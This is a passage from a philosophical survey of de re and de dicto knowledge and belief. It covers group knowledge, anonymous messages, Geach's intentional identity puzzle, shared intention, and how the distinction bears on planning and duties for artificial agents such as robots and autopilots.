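To define common knowledge for such a group, Bílková and colleagues again follow chains of open worlds, but each step must follow an agent who is a member of the group in the world the chain has reached. Both a and b are supporters in w, so a chain starting there can follow a to v or b to u. Only a is a supporter in v, and a's open worlds there are w and v. Only b is a supporter in u, and b's open worlds there are w and u. No chain from w therefore reaches s. Trump was impeached or lost the election in w,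 v and u, so in w this is common knowledge among Trump supporters. It is not common knowledge between a and b as individuals, even though they are the only supporters in w, because a chain can then follow a from w to v and b from v to s, where Trump was neither impeached nor defeated.

The reverse can happen too. In v the only troll is b, who knows that Trump did not lose. This is common knowledge in the ordinary sense for the group containing only b. But it is not common knowledge among "the trolls", because b considers s possible, where a is also a troll, and in s, a considers u possible, where Trump lost. Common knowledge among the trolls thus depends on who *might* be a troll, and it seems right that people who act under a shared label have to take into account others they can't identify.

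An older definition, from work on distributed computer systems, is based instead on what an agent knows *on condition that* it is in the group. For example, the group might be the processors that work correctly, and a faulty processor may not know that it is faulty. Agent b does better in u under this definition, because u is the only world he considers possible in which he is a troll. He therefore knows that if he is a troll, some troll knows that Trump lost. This definition seems better for designers who want every working component to act correctly, whatever the broken ones do.

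For distributed knowledge of φ, Bílková and colleagues require a non-empty set of actual members whose pooled information entails φ, so an empty group has no distributed knowledge, not even of logical truths. In w, the supporters have distributed knowledge that Trump was both impeached and defeated, though neither knows both. The definition does not require them to be able to find each other. Agent a does not know that b is a supporter, so if she were invited to compare notes with fellow supporters, she would be unsure whom to ask. This is another way to fail the availability test that Habgood-Coote applied to the string quartet.

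### Anonymous messages and anonymous records

People sometimes want to remain anonymous. In *Anonymous Public Announcements*, Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues (2025) study messages such as a whistle-blower's report or a sentence a student writes on the blackboard before class. If a signs a message φ, everyone learns that a knows φ, and if the message is unsigned, they learn that someone in the room knows φ. An unsigned message still differs from an announcement that someone knows φ, because a particular person wrote it and knows that they did.

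The model therefore splits each world into several, one for each agent who knows φ there and so could have written the message. An agent can't tell two of the new worlds apart if she couldn't tell the original worlds apart and she is the author in both or in neither. After the message, everyone knows de dicto that someone wrote it, and the author hopes that nobody else knows of any particular agent that they wrote it.

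Whether the writer stays anonymous depends on what the others already know. If only two people could have written the note, and both know this, each can tell when the other did it. Anonymity requires at least three possible authors, but three are not always enough. Suppose a, b and c all know φ, but a thinks it possible that only she and b know it. In that case b would recognise her as the author, so if a is careful, she won't write. In the example of Ågotnes and colleagues, c can work this out and knows that b can too. If c wrote the note, b would rule out a and himself, leaving only c. So c won't write either, and nobody can write safely.

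Ågotnes and colleagues call φ *safe* if it is true and some three agents know it, know that some three agents know it, and so on without end. This resembles common knowledge but is weaker, since the three may be different people at each step. In one example, agent a can't tell whether the other two possible authors are b and c or b and d, but it is safe for her to write in both cases. Ågotnes and colleagues say that she knows de dicto, but not de re, that it is safe.

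The paper proves that after a safe anonymous message, it is common knowledge that nobody except the author knows who wrote it. It also proves that if everyone knows the author meant to stay anonymous, the message has the same effect as a public announcement that φ is safe. Readers then learn more than φ, because they can rule out every situation in which the message would have been unsafe.

The guarantee holds against each reader alone, but it can fail when readers combine what they know. Suppose everyone knows that only a, b and c could have written the note, and a did. Agents b and c each know that they didn't write it. Neither knows who did, but together they have distributed knowledge that it was a. A fourth possible author would protect a from any two of the others, but not from all three. The model also leaves out probabilities, so it doesn't cover a reader who can't strictly rule out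 b and c but is still almost certain that a wrote the note, because of a's spelling or history of complaints.

Hiding who wrote a message differs from hiding whom a record is about. *De re/de dicto distinction* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) applies the same two terms to data anonymity, and the operators R_n and D_n show how. Suppose a clinic releases its files with numbers in place of names, and a researcher reads that patient 4471 has diabetes. If n is the name 4471, she has D_n(has diabetes), which is knowledge about a record. She does not know of any particular person that they have diabetes, so R_n(has diabetes) is false of her. If she later learns that Ines is the only patient who fits the age and postcode in that record, she knows who 4471 is, and her knowledge about the record becomes knowledge about Ines.

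A common safeguard, *k-anonymity*, requires each record to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. Suppose three records fit Ines equally well, so the researcher can't tell which is hers. If only one of the three patients has diabetes, the researcher can't tell whether it is Ines. But if all three have it, the researcher knows that Ines has diabetes. This is de re knowledge of Ines, even though the researcher still doesn't know who patient 4471 is.

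## Can a group's belief be about one particular thing?

Two people can have beliefs about the same man even if one knows him only by his face and the other only by his voice. Presumably he connects their beliefs, since both trace back to him. But groups also share false beliefs, and in those cases there may be no man to connect the members' beliefs.

### Hob, Nob and the witch

Peter Geach raised this problem in *Intentional identity* (1967). Later writers often use a version of his example in which Nob has a belief, whereas Geach's Nob only wonders:

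Hob thinks a witch blighted Bob's mare, and Nob thinks she killed Cob's sow.

Geach used the term *intentional identity* for attitudes that have a common focus, whether or not anything exists there. *Intentional identity* (van Rooij 2021) retells a story by Walter Edelberg that shows how the sentence can be true. The newspapers report that a witch called Samantha is attacking farm animals. There is no witch, and the animals fell ill naturally. After reading the paper, Hob decides that Samantha blighted Bob's mare, and Nob decides that she killed Cob's sow. Nob has never heard of Hob or the mare.

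*Distinguishing belief objects* (Haslinger and Schmitt, 2021) contrasts this with a story in which the newspapers report three witches. Hob believes that one of them blighted the mare and Nob believes that one of them killed the sow, but neither has any idea which one. The sentence is no longer true, so Hob and Nob both believing in witches is not enough to make it true.

Write B_h and B_n for "Hob believes that" and "Nob believes that", W(x) for "x is a witch", M(x) for "x blighted Bob's mare" and S(x) for "x killed Cob's sow". The plain de re formula is

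∃x(W(x) ∧ B_h M(x) ∧ B_n S(x)).

This is false because there are no witches. Moving W(x) into Hob's belief doesn't help, because the formula would still require a real person whom Hob and Nob both suspect, and they may suspect nobody they have ever come across. The plain de dicto formula is

B_h ∃x(W(x) ∧ M(x)) ∧ B_n S(x).

Here the last x is outside the scope of ∃x, so it stands for nothing. Replacing it with the description "the witch who blighted Bob's mare" doesn't work, because Nob has never heard of the mare. If we instead have Nob believe only that some witch killed Cob's sow, the formula is also true in the story of the three witches.

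### What Hob and Nob might have in common

One proposal is that a causal chain must link the two beliefs, such as a conversation or a newspaper article that both men read. This resembles Kaplan's causal condition on names, but the chain leads back to a false report instead of a person. The men don't need to share a name for the witch. In an example from Chen's *Intentional Identity and Coordination* (2017), the newspaper reports only that a witch has been terrorising the town, and the sentence still seems true.

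However, van Rooij thinks there are convincing examples in which the sentence is appropriate without any causal link. A causal link also seems insufficient, because Hob and Nob could have read about the three witches in the same article.

Another approach requires the two thoughts to be coordinated, so that they play the same role even if their content differs. *The Philosopher's Stone and Other Mythical Objects* (Salmon 2015) reconstructs a proposal of this kind from Geach's later work. On this proposal, Hob and Nob each have a representation of a witch, and the two stand for the same thing even if Hob thinks of "Maggoty Meg" and Nob of "the Wicked Witch of the West". Salmon objects that we would need to explain how two representations can stand for the same thing when neither stands for anything.

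Tyler Burge suggested that the community believes a witch is wreaking havoc, and that Hob's and Nob's thoughts both refer back to the witch of that belief. Salmon replies that Geach's sentence contains no claim about what a community believes. He seems right about what the sentence means, but Burge's analysis could still describe how Hob and Nob came to have a common focus. We would then have to explain what gives the community's belief its focus.

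Salmon's solution is that a false theory can create an abstract object for beliefs to be about. The astronomer Le Verrier believed that a planet called Vulcan disturbed Mercury's orbit. There is no such planet, but according to Salmon, the theory created a *mythical planet*, and Le Verrier's beliefs were about it. A mythical planet is not a planet, just as a toy duck is not a duck. On this view, there is also an abstract object that Hob and Nob both take to be a witch.

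Other philosophers use merely possible witches instead of mythical ones. Salmon answers that many possible witches could have blighted the mare, and nothing connects Hob and Nob to one in particular. *Which witch is which?* (2018) argues that no such object, mythical or merely possible, explains a common focus. Salmon does seem to need an account of how many mythical witches a set of rumours creates. If two unrelated hoaxes create two and one newspaper story creates one, then the source of the beliefs, rather than a mythical witch, explains their common focus.

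These approaches have a further problem, which Edelberg discovered. In a version by Sandgren that van Rooij quotes, Hob and Nob run a witch-hunting business. They agree that a witch working alone blighted Bob's mare. The next day they investigate the death of Cob's sow. Nob thinks the same witch killed it, but Hob thinks a different witch did. The original sentence is true of them, but this one is not:

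Nob thinks a witch killed Cob's sow, and Hob thinks she blighted Bob's mare.

If some mythical or possible witch made the first sentence true, she should also make the second true, because Hob blames her for the mare and Nob blames her for the sow. Having a common source is symmetric, so it can't explain the difference on its own either.

The difference makes sense if "she" is short for a description taken from the first half of the sentence. Nob thinks that the witch who blighted the mare killed the sow, but Hob does not think that the witch who killed the sow blighted the mare. But this analysis failed for Samantha. Van Rooij considers more sophisticated versions, in which each clause changes the context for the next, and finds that they have the same problem. He remarks that sometimes only the person reporting the beliefs links them. If so, whether Hob and Nob believe in "the same witch"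 depends partly on how that person keeps track of witches.

### Two monsters in a castle

Haslinger and Schmitt study the opposite question of when people's beliefs are about *different* things. Abe and Bert spend a night in a castle. Abe thinks he hears a zombie in his room, and later Bert thinks he sees a griffin on his bed. Neither monster exists, and the two men don't discuss it. Many speakers, though not all, accept this report:

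Abe and Bert believed that two monsters were roaming the castle.

Neither man believes this himself. Linguists call such a reading *cumulative*, because the members' contributions add up. In the same way, "Abe and Bert read three books" can be true if Abe read two of them and Bert read the other.

The monsters have to be different enough, though. If Abe thinks he heard some monster at one o'clock and Bert thinks he heard some monster at two, the report is not true. Conflicting beliefs aren't enough either. Suppose Abe thinks four monsters live nearby, Bert thinks five do, and each thinks he heard one of them. They can't both be right, but the monsters still don't count as two.

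Whether the beliefs have separate causes does not settle whether the report is true. If a single noise in the pipes convinces Abe that there is a zombie and Bert that there is a griffin, Haslinger and Schmitt judge the report true. But if the pipes wake Abe and the fridge wakes Bert, and each suspects a monster of no particular kind, they judge it not true. Causes may play some role in the case of Hob and Nob, but they don't seem to determine how many monsters are counted here.

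Haslinger and Schmitt propose a condition based on the believers' own standards. They use individual concepts, like Aloni's, but allow a concept to pick out nothing in some worlds. The report is true if there are two concepts of monsters, f and g, such that:

- each man believes that the monster picked out by f is roaming the castle, or believes this of g;
- at least one man believes it of f, and at least one believes it of g;
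- each man thinks that if both monsters existed, they would be different monsters.

The last condition is counterfactual because Abe may deny that there are griffins and still think that a griffin would not be a zombie. More exactly, f and g count as distinct for Abe if there are worlds where both pick something out, and f(w) ≠ g(w) in every world w that he considers most plausible among these. The same must hold for Bert.

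Haslinger and Schmitt use the believers' standards because of a case about ghosts. Abe thinks he saw a tall, red-haired ghost, and Bert a short, black-haired one. Both are sure that ghosts can't change their appearance, but their friend Roy is sure that any ghosts there are can. Haslinger and Schmitt find it acceptable in German for Roy to say that the two men believe two ghosts were in the castle, and to add that it was probably the same one. They admit such cases need more empirical work, and they do not claim that their condition also solves Geach's puzzle.

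Robert Pasternak had offered a different account, in which people collectively believe whatever follows from their relevant beliefs taken together. This is close to distributed knowledge. But suppose Ada believes that every man at a party will fall in love with her, and Bea is certain that Roy will be the only man there. Together these beliefs entail that Roy will fall in love with Ada, yet it sounds false to say that Ada and Bea believe this. The case has the same structure as account 17, where pooling turned de dicto into de re knowledge, but apparently we can't take that step so freely in ordinary reports. Haslinger and Schmitt grant that Pasternak's account works for some of his examples, so cumulative readings may not explain every case.

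None of this requires a group mind. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, distinguishes claims about several people together from claims about a group as a single thing. "Abe and Bert" refers to two people, and a report can be true of them together without being true of each, and without there being a third thing that has the belief. In the castle, nobody is in a position to act on the belief that there are two monsters, for example by setting two traps.

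The report "They believe that there are two monsters" doesn't rule out a group mind either. Suppose the castle had a night watch that recorded the zombie and the griffin in its log and sent out two guards. By List and Pettit's definition, the watch might believe that there were two monsters even if no guard had read the whole log. The report would then be true of the watch and of Abe and Bert, for different reasons.

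### One quarry, two descriptions

People who act together have more need to agree about which thing they have in mind. Olle Blomberg describes a hunting case in a conference abstract in the Center for Subjectivity Research's *Thinking (About) Groups* (2014). You are after the animal that casts a shadow, which we call Shadow, and I am after the animal that rustles the leaves, which we call Rustle. We both think there are two animals, but there is only one. You expect my pursuit of Rustle to distract Shadow, and I expect your pursuit of Shadow to distract Rustle. Each of us intends to help catch what is in fact one animal, and each relies on the other's hunt. But we are using each other's hunts as distractions, and it would be odd to say that we share an intention to catch the animal.

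Some accounts of shared intention exclude this case by requiring the partners to think of their goal in the same way. Blomberg cites Michael Bratman, among others, as making this assumption. But suppose you are almost deaf, I am almost blind, and we both know there is only one animal. You can think of it only by its shadow and I only by its rustling, yet there seems to be no good reason to deny that we are hunting it together.

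Blomberg therefore requires each partner to believe or assume that there is *a single end* that both intend to contribute to. The partners don't have to describe it the same way, but each must take both descriptions to fit the same thing. A partner who can't hear the rustling can still think of the animal as "the one my partner is after".

Blomberg's condition also applies to Hob and Nob. If they set out to catch whoever blighted the mare, both assume that they are after the same witch, and they can hunt her together although she doesn't exist. If Hob goes after the witch who blighted the mare while Nob goes after the one who killed the sow, only Nob thinks that they are after the same witch, so they don't meet the condition for sharing an intention. A real object is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a joint intention to have a common focus.

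### Knowing that a belief is ours

Like Perry in the supermarket, a group can fail to recognise itself. Suppose a committee reads that an unnamed committee has overspent, votes to reprimand it, and then discovers that the figures are its own. Before the discovery, the members believed of a particular committee that it had overspent, but they lacked the thought "it's us".

Schmid (2017), in *The subject of "We intend"*, argues that "we" thoughts involve a plural form of self-knowledge. He starts with the singular case, "I intend". When I intend to do something, I can't be mistaken about who intends it, and I know what I intend without watching myself. I can't sincerely add that I don't care whether I do it. I am also normally the authority on my own intentions.

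Schmid points out that "we intend" seems to lack all of these features. I may be wrong about who is included, and I need to know what the others are doing. I can think our plan a bad one, and a visitor may know better than I do what my department has decided. Schmid replies that each feature has a plural version. Partners who have agreed on something don't usually work out their plan by observing one another; they use the plan to correct one another. Disagreement with the plan gives them a reason to talk it over. People also ask members what a group thinks because members help decide what it thinks, not only because they can see what goes on inside it.

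A person might, however, think "let's do this" about herself and what turns out to be a shop-window dummy, in which case there is no "we". Schmid answers that a thought people really share has a different form from one in a single head. He also answers that "I" thoughts can go wrong too, as when someone plans a paper with a colleague, forgets that the plan was joint, and comes to think "I intend to write this paper". This second answer is less convincing, because the forgetful planner is wrong about whose project it is but does intend to write the paper, and is not mistaken about who has that intention.

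Schmid's main argument for a plural subject is that one can intend only one's own actions. Neither partner alone can dance a tango, so the couple must intend it. If we deny this, he says, there is never one tango, only two well-matched individual dances. Bratman's followers can reject the premise and say that each partner intends that the two of them dance. Schmid is more convincing when he answers the objection that a plural subject would be a mysterious third dancer. He says that a subject is a way of intending, not an extra thing. When I go for a walk alone, for example, nothing called "the I" comes with me.

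On this view, the members themselves are aware of the attitude as theirs. Lukas Schwengerer proposed in 2022 that a group can know its own mind even when no member does. He extended Bird's story of the physicist and the mathematician, whose assistant publishes a paper concluding that q once both their results arrive. Schwengerer added a passage to the paper, written in advance, stating that the team intends to investigate a further question. When the paper appears, neither scientist knows that q has been proved, so neither knows that the team now has this intention. Schwengerer holds that the team knows, because its published statement has authority.

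Jared Peterson disputes this in *Groups that Fly Blind*. No member could defend the claim if someone questioned the team about its intention, and the supposed knowledge plays no part in any member's plans. Peterson suggests that readers would accept the statement only because they assume the scientists have talked to each other. The argument seems persuasive, though it leaves open whether the team could come to know its intention through a procedure that did guide its work.

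*Self-Knowledge in Joint Acceptance Accounts* (Schwengerer 2024) gives conditions that involve the members more closely. A group knows that it has an attitude if it has the attitude, its operative members jointly accept that it does, and they accept this because they believe that they jointly accepted the attitude. Schwengerer also notes that it is usually odd to ask a person how she knows what she believes, but a group can sensibly answer by pointing to a vote or a discussion. Such an answer fits a company better than Schmid's "just knowing", which seems to suit two people out for a walk.

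Even a sense of "us" may not be enough to identify the group. The seven students in Kallestrup's example belong to both the Library Committee and the Squash Club, so if they all think "we need more money", the thought could be about either group. Presumably the capacity in which they think it, together with what they would do about it, again determines which group they mean.

### Whose link to the object counts?

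Philosophers designed their theories of group belief mainly to explain when a group believes something, and have said less about what connects the belief to a particular object. A simple case shows how the theories differ. Vera, one of a town council's five members, has inspected a cracked beech by the school. The others have only read her report, which calls it "tree 12". The council concludes that tree 12 is dangerous. Which member's link to the beech, if any, makes this a belief about that particular tree?

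On a simple summative account, the council has a belief about that particular tree only if enough members each have their own link to it. Whether the other four have such a link depends on one's view of de re belief. Their name for the tree traces back to the tree through Vera, so it meets Kaplan's causal condition, but it may not be as vivid as he requires. If it isn't, the council will have no belief about that particular tree until more members go and look at it.

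The simple account also has the opposite problem of attributing beliefs to groups too readily. Suppose three members have each walked past the beech by a different route and think it dangerous, but each believes that the others are talking about some other tree. A majority believes of one tree that it is dangerous, so on the simple account the council believes this too, though its members would deny that they agree about anything. As with the hunters, they also need to think they have the same tree in mind. Roelofs's account of joint belief does better. It requires each person to hold the belief and all of them to be disposed to act on it together, which normally means that they know what the others believe.

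If a group believes what its members jointly accept, not every member needs an independent link to the tree, since the others can rely on Vera's. But her link must have helped to produce the view they accepted. If nobody had reported on any tree and the council simply resolved that the most dangerous tree in town should come down, its belief would not be about a particular tree, as in the shortest spy case. That would be true even if one councillor privately knew which tree it was, so long as she said nothing and her knowledge did not influence the resolution.

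For List and Pettit, what matters is how the council's beliefs guide its actions. Vera's link to the beech counts because her report sends the tree surgeons to it. If she leaves, a numbered tag on the trunk and a map in the office could direct them there instead. Hiller and Randall, who allow a group to know what none of its members knows, could say that the council's belief is still about the beech after everyone has forgotten the tree, so no member's link to it would be needed.

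Anyone who takes this view has to give up Kaplan's demand for vividness or find an equivalent for it in an office. A plausible substitute is the ability to keep track of the tree. If someone moved the tag to a healthy oak, the council would need a way to discover the mistake, such as a photograph or the location on the map. Without one, its records would still come from the beech, but its tree surgeons would cut down the oak.

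Distributed knowledge gives another answer. In the account 17 example, the link to Smith came from combining what the two offices knew, but the model assumed that both could keep track of her. Real group members have to work out whether they have the same person or thing in mind, and they may get it wrong if each has only seen a shadow or heard a rustle.

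## What does the distinction change for the design of an artificial agent?

The town council could resolve that its most dangerous tree should come down without knowing which tree that was, but its tree surgeons could not have felled a tree on that basis. A robot can be in the same position. Suppose it faces a lock with 1,000 possible codes, from 000 to 999, and exactly one of them opens it. Write O(x) for "code x opens the lock" and r for the robot. Then

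K_r ∃x O(x)

is true, but

∃x K_r O(x)

is false. The robot knows that some code opens the lock, but there is no code of which it knows this. It leaves open 1,000 worlds, one for each code. "Enter the code that opens the lock" would succeed in all of them, yet the robot can't follow this instruction, because the keypad needs three digits.

### Knowing what action to take

Early planning programs avoided the problem by assuming complete information. STRIPS (1971) described each action with three lists: the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts that may no longer hold afterwards, and the facts that the action makes true. For opening a safe, a programmer could add "the agent knows the combination" to the first list. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Action*, objected that this misses the general requirement that an agent know what action to take. Opening a safe requires knowing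 the combination, just as telephoning someone requires knowing their number and pushing a block to a certain place requires knowing where that place is.

Moore treats most actions as general procedures applied to particular objects. Someone who knows how to dial combinations, and knows which combination and which safe are meant, knows what action to perform. But "the combination of the safe" is a non-rigid name, so "dialling the combination of the safe" describes different actions in different possible worlds. Moore compares a rigid name for an action to a computer program, because an agent that has such a name can carry out the action if physical conditions allow.

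For a simple action α, an agent a can achieve φ by doing α, in Moore's sense, if it meets two conditions:

- a knows what action α is, that is, ∃x K_a(x = α);
- a knows that doing α will result in φ.

If α is "entering the code that opens the lock", the robot meets only the second condition. If α is "entering 417", it meets only the first, even if 417 is the right code. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed, roughly, that a person can open a safe if some action is feasible for them and would in fact open it. Moore replied that anyone who can turn a dial would then be able to open any safe, since dialling the right numbers is always feasible.

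For Moore, knowing which object is meant usually means knowing a *standard name* for it, a name whose reference is known to everyone who understands the language. John knows what Bill's telephone number is if he knows that it is 321-1234, but not if he knows only that Bill and Mary have the same number. Moore admits that a standard name isn't always needed, since someone who pockets an unusual rock knows what is in his pocket even though the rock has no such name.

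An artificial agent's basic actions largely determine how it must identify an object to act on it. Moore considers the instruction to put one block on another. A robot may know which two blocks these are and still be unable to obey, because it doesn't know where they are. Moore defines the action as a series of hand movements to the blocks' locations, so the robot must know those locations to carry it out. In Aloni's account, whether we identify cards by suit or by position depends on context. Here the robot has to identify the blocks by position because of how its hand works.

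### Finding out on the way

The robot doesn't have to know the code when it sets out. If someone has left the code on a piece of paper, it can read the paper and then enter the code. Under Moore's rule for sequences, an agent can achieve φ by doing α and then β if, by doing α, it can put itself in a position to achieve φ by doing β. Only the first action has to be one that it can identify in advance. If [read] means "after reading the paper", the robot knows the following before it starts:

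K_r [read] ∃x K_r O(x).

It knows that it will have de re knowledge of the code, though it doesn't have it yet.

Some observations are only useful to an agent that can interpret them. Moore's example is litmus paper, which shows whether a solution is acid or alkaline. Someone who sees a red strip on a table learns only its colour. To learn that the solution is acid, they must also know that somebody has just dipped the strip in it, and how the colour depends on the acidity. A planner that lists "knows whether the solution is acid" as a direct effect of the test can use this test, but can't work out for itself that some other procedure would also test for acidity.

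Without the paper, the robot can try 000, then 001, and so on. This takes at most 1,000 attempts, and 500.5 on average if all the codes are equally likely. There is no code that the robot knows to be right, but there is a *plan* that it knows will work, provided that it can tell after each attempt whether the lock has opened. If the lock shuts down for good after three wrong codes, no such plan exists, and the robot has at most a 3 in 1,000 chance of opening it. So the robot needs de re knowledge of something to do, but this doesn't always require de re knowledge of the object that the instruction describes.

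Moore's conditions concern guaranteed success, so they don't cover a robot that is 95% sure of a code and reasonably tries it. They also leave out skills. An expert on piano technique who has never practised can't play, and Moore treats what the expert lacks as a physical precondition rather than knowledge.

### Asking a knowledge base

An agent can look for missing information only if it can represent that the information is missing. In 1981, Levesque argued in *The Interaction with Incomplete Knowledge Bases* that we need a language that can refer both to the subject matter and to the state of the knowledge base, the store of facts that a program uses.

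Suppose a university's knowledge base contains the fact that someone teaches the logic course, but not who. With T(x) for "x teaches logic" and K for "it is known in the knowledge base that", the system should answer yes to "∃x T(x)?" and no to "∃x K T(x)?". A program that checks whether the course will run needs only the first answer, but one that sends the teacher a room number needs the second. A query language that can describe only teachers and courses, without an operator like K, can't express the second question.

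The language also affects what people can tell the base. If a registrar enters Ana and Ben as logic teachers and adds that the list is complete, that last statement is about the list as well as the university. It lets the program conclude that Carla does not teach logic. Without it, the program should treat the question about Carla as open. *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984) goes further and defines a knowledge base by what one can ask it and tell it, regardless of how it stores the facts. On this approach, whether the base knows who teaches logic depends on how it answers. This is useful for a designer but does not settle what connects the base's records to Ana.

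### Knowing that a plan exists and having one

The same distinction applies to whole plans. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) gives the example of an agent who comes to a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, and she doesn't know which is which. She knows that some strategy leads to prosperity, but she doesn't know how to get there.

Belardinelli (2014), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies*, gives a version with an opponent. Player A secretly chooses 0 or 1, and then B chooses 0 or 1. If the numbers match, A wins, and otherwise B does. When B's turn comes, these two claims differ:

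K_B ∃y (B wins by playing y)

∃y K_B (B wins by playing y)

It is true that B knows one of the two numbers will win, since 1 beats 0 and 0 beats 1. It should be false that there is a particular number B knows will win, because B can't tell which number A has chosen. Belardinelli calls these de dicto and de re knowledge of a strategy, respectively, and holds that an agent ideally needs de re knowledge.

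However, putting the quantifier first isn't enough. In Belardinelli's formal definitions, a strategy can depend on the complete state of the game, which includes A's secret number. "Play whichever number A did not choose" is then a single strategy, and B knows that it wins. The second claim is therefore true under these definitions, although Belardinelli reports that it is false. To get the intended result, we have to limit B to *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same move in any two situations that B can't tell apart. "Play whichever number A did not choose" is much like "enter the code that opens the lock", and uniformity excludes it for the same reason that Moore asks for a rigid name.

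Uniformity isn't enough on its own either. At the fork, "go left" and "go right" are both uniform, and in each world one of them works, so the agent knows that some uniform strategy works without knowing which. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari et al., 2017) therefore defines knowing how to achieve φ as having a uniform strategy that the agent can carry out and knows will achieve φ. The search through the 1,000 codes meets this definition, because the robot's next move depends only on what it has already tried and seen.

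In *Epistemic Skills*, Liang and Wáng (2025) associate ∃x K_a φ(x) in general with "knowing how" and K_a ∃x φ(x) with "knowing that". This works if x stands for a plan, but if x stands for a person, the first formula expresses knowing who. Mira can know who has her key without knowing how to get it back. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) describes Hintikka's more general view that knowing who, what or where is knowing an answer to the corresponding question.

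The agent that knows the plan may not be the one that carries it out. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) discusses Wojciech Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek's operator for saying that one group has a strategy which another group knows will succeed. If the control room knows that the code is 417, the robot has a strategy that the control room knows will work, but the robot can't use it until somebody sends it the digits. The operator also covers distributed knowledge. If one technician knows the first digit and another knows the last two, the pair has distributed knowledge of a strategy for the robot, though neither could direct the robot alone.

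Sometimes the goal itself concerns what others know. With Kh_1 φ for "agent 1 knows how to achieve φ", a formula from *Knowing How to Plan* (2021) expresses a task of this kind:

Kh_1(K_2 φ ∧ ¬K_3 K_2 φ).

Agent 1 knows how to let agent 2 know φ while keeping agent 3 from knowing that agent 2 knows it. For instance, a robot might have to give a technician a code without letting a visitor find out that the technician has it.

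Whether this succeeds can depend on what the visitor knows about the robot's strategy. In a card example in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), player b can infer from player a's action that she holds a certain card, but only if he knows her strategy. If he knows it and she isn't aware that he does, he learns which card she has without her knowing. An agent that has to keep a secret therefore needs to consider what others know about its strategy, as well as what they can see.

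Variables for agents and objects make planning tasks easier to write down. The logic that Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig use for social networks allows the knower to be a variable, and *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) applies this logic to planning. Suppose ten agents can tell each other the code of the lock. Without variables, a planner needs a separate action for every combination of speaker, listener and code, or 10 × 9 × 1,000 = 90,000 actions. With variables, "x tells y that the code is z" covers them all. The designer can also make it a goal that the robot knows who has the code, not only that someone does, in case it has to ask for it.

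### When does awareness create a duty?

Duties often depend on what a person is aware of. A driver who is aware of an approaching ambulance must make way for it, and a doctor who is aware that someone is ill may have to help. In *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, published in November 2025, Pavel Naumov and Alexandra Pavlova argue that "aware" is ambiguous in such rules.

One of their autopilots slows down after it becomes aware of a conference attendee crossing the road. It knows that there is a person ahead, but it needn't know that she is attending a conference. Another slows down after it becomes aware that a police car is following it. It has heard the siren but may not know which of the vehicles behind it is the police car. Write A(x) for "x is an attendee", C(x) for "x is crossing the road", P(x) for "x is a police car", B(x) for "x is driving behind" and K for what the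 autopilot knows. The two kinds of awareness are

∃x(A(x) ∧ K C(x))

K ∃x(P(x) ∧ B(x)).

Naumov and Pavlova call the first de re and the second de dicto. They then define two operators without quantifiers. Unlike R_n and D_n, the operators for knowledge about a name and its bearer, these contain no names:

- Rφ is true of a in world w if some agent b has the property φ in w, and b is present in every world that a can't tell apart from w.
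- Dφ is true of a in world w if every world that a can't tell apart from w contains some agent with the property φ.

The main example is set outside a museum in Singapore. Ann has ordered a self-driving car from WeRide and has received a message that it has arrived. The car is round the corner, where she can't see it. An unmarked police car is right in front of her, and for all she knows, it is the WeRide car.

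| | World w₁ (actual) | World w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Car b, round the corner | WeRide car | not there |
| Car c, by the entrance | police car | WeRide car |

R(is a police car) is true of Ann in w₁ because car c is a police car there and is present in both worlds. D(is a police car) is false of her because w₂ contains no police car. D(is a WeRide car) is true because both worlds contain a WeRide car, but R(is a WeRide car) is false because the only WeRide car in w₁, car b, is missing from w₂.

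De re awareness of a police car doesn't imply de dicto awareness of one. Ann has to know that the object exists, and it has to actually be a police car, but she doesn't have to know that it is one. Such awareness is weaker than de re knowledge as Hintikka or Moore would express it. Moore had noticed the difference in the sentence "John knows a transistor is burned out". John might see smoke coming from a certain part and know that this thing is burned out, without knowing that it is a transistor. This claim is weaker than saying there is something he knows to be a burned-out transistor.

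The operator R is even weaker than Naumov and Pavlova's formula for the attendee. The formula requires the autopilot to know that she is crossing the road. R(is an attendee crossing the road) requires only that she is crossing and that the autopilot knows she exists. It would be true of an autopilot that had her on a passenger list but did not know she was in front of the car. The trigger for a reasonable braking rule has to include what the autopilot knows about where she is.

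Several of the axioms bear on how to write such rules:

- Dφ → KDφ. An agent that is de dicto aware of something knows that it is. Naumov and Pavlova note that the corresponding principle for R fails. Ann is de re aware of a police car in w₁ but not in w₂, and she can't tell which world she is in.
- R(φ ∨ ψ) → Rφ ∨ Rψ. If an agent is de re aware of something that is a police car or an ambulance, it is de re aware of a police car or de re aware of an ambulance. This fails for D, since a siren can reveal that there is an emergency vehicle without revealing which kind.
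- D(Rφ ∨ Dφ) → Dφ. An agent that knows that somebody is aware of a police car, in either sense, knows that there is a police car.

Other axioms state that an agent is always aware of itself and that nobody can be aware of something with a contradictory property. Naumov and Pavlova prove that their axioms, together with the standard axioms for knowledge, are sound and complete, which means one can derive all the valid formulas and no others from them.

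Because Dφ implies KDφ, an agent can check whether a duty triggered by de dicto awareness applies to it. It can't always do this when the trigger is de re awareness. If an autopilot mistakes an unmarked ambulance for a delivery van and overtakes it, the autopilot has been de re aware of an ambulance and has not made way, but it could not have known from its own information that the duty applied. An investigator who knows the vehicle was an ambulance could still apply the rule afterwards, so the de re reading seems better suited to assigning responsibility than to guiding the machine.

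De dicto awareness may not be enough for guidance either. Suppose the autopilot detects a siren and two vehicles behind it, one of which is an unmarked police car. Both R(is a police car) and D(is a police car) are true of the autopilot, but it doesn't know which vehicle is the police car. It can pull over and let both vehicles past, but it can't let the police car through while staying ahead of the other.

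Naumov and Pavlova's rules for a guard and a robot of series i17 show how much the exact wording matters. A guard must report any sighting of an i17. Naumov and Pavlova describe the trigger as de dicto awareness, but their formula requires a particular robot that the guard knows to be an i17. The operator D would also be true of a guard who had only heard that an i17 was somewhere in the building, without seeing one.

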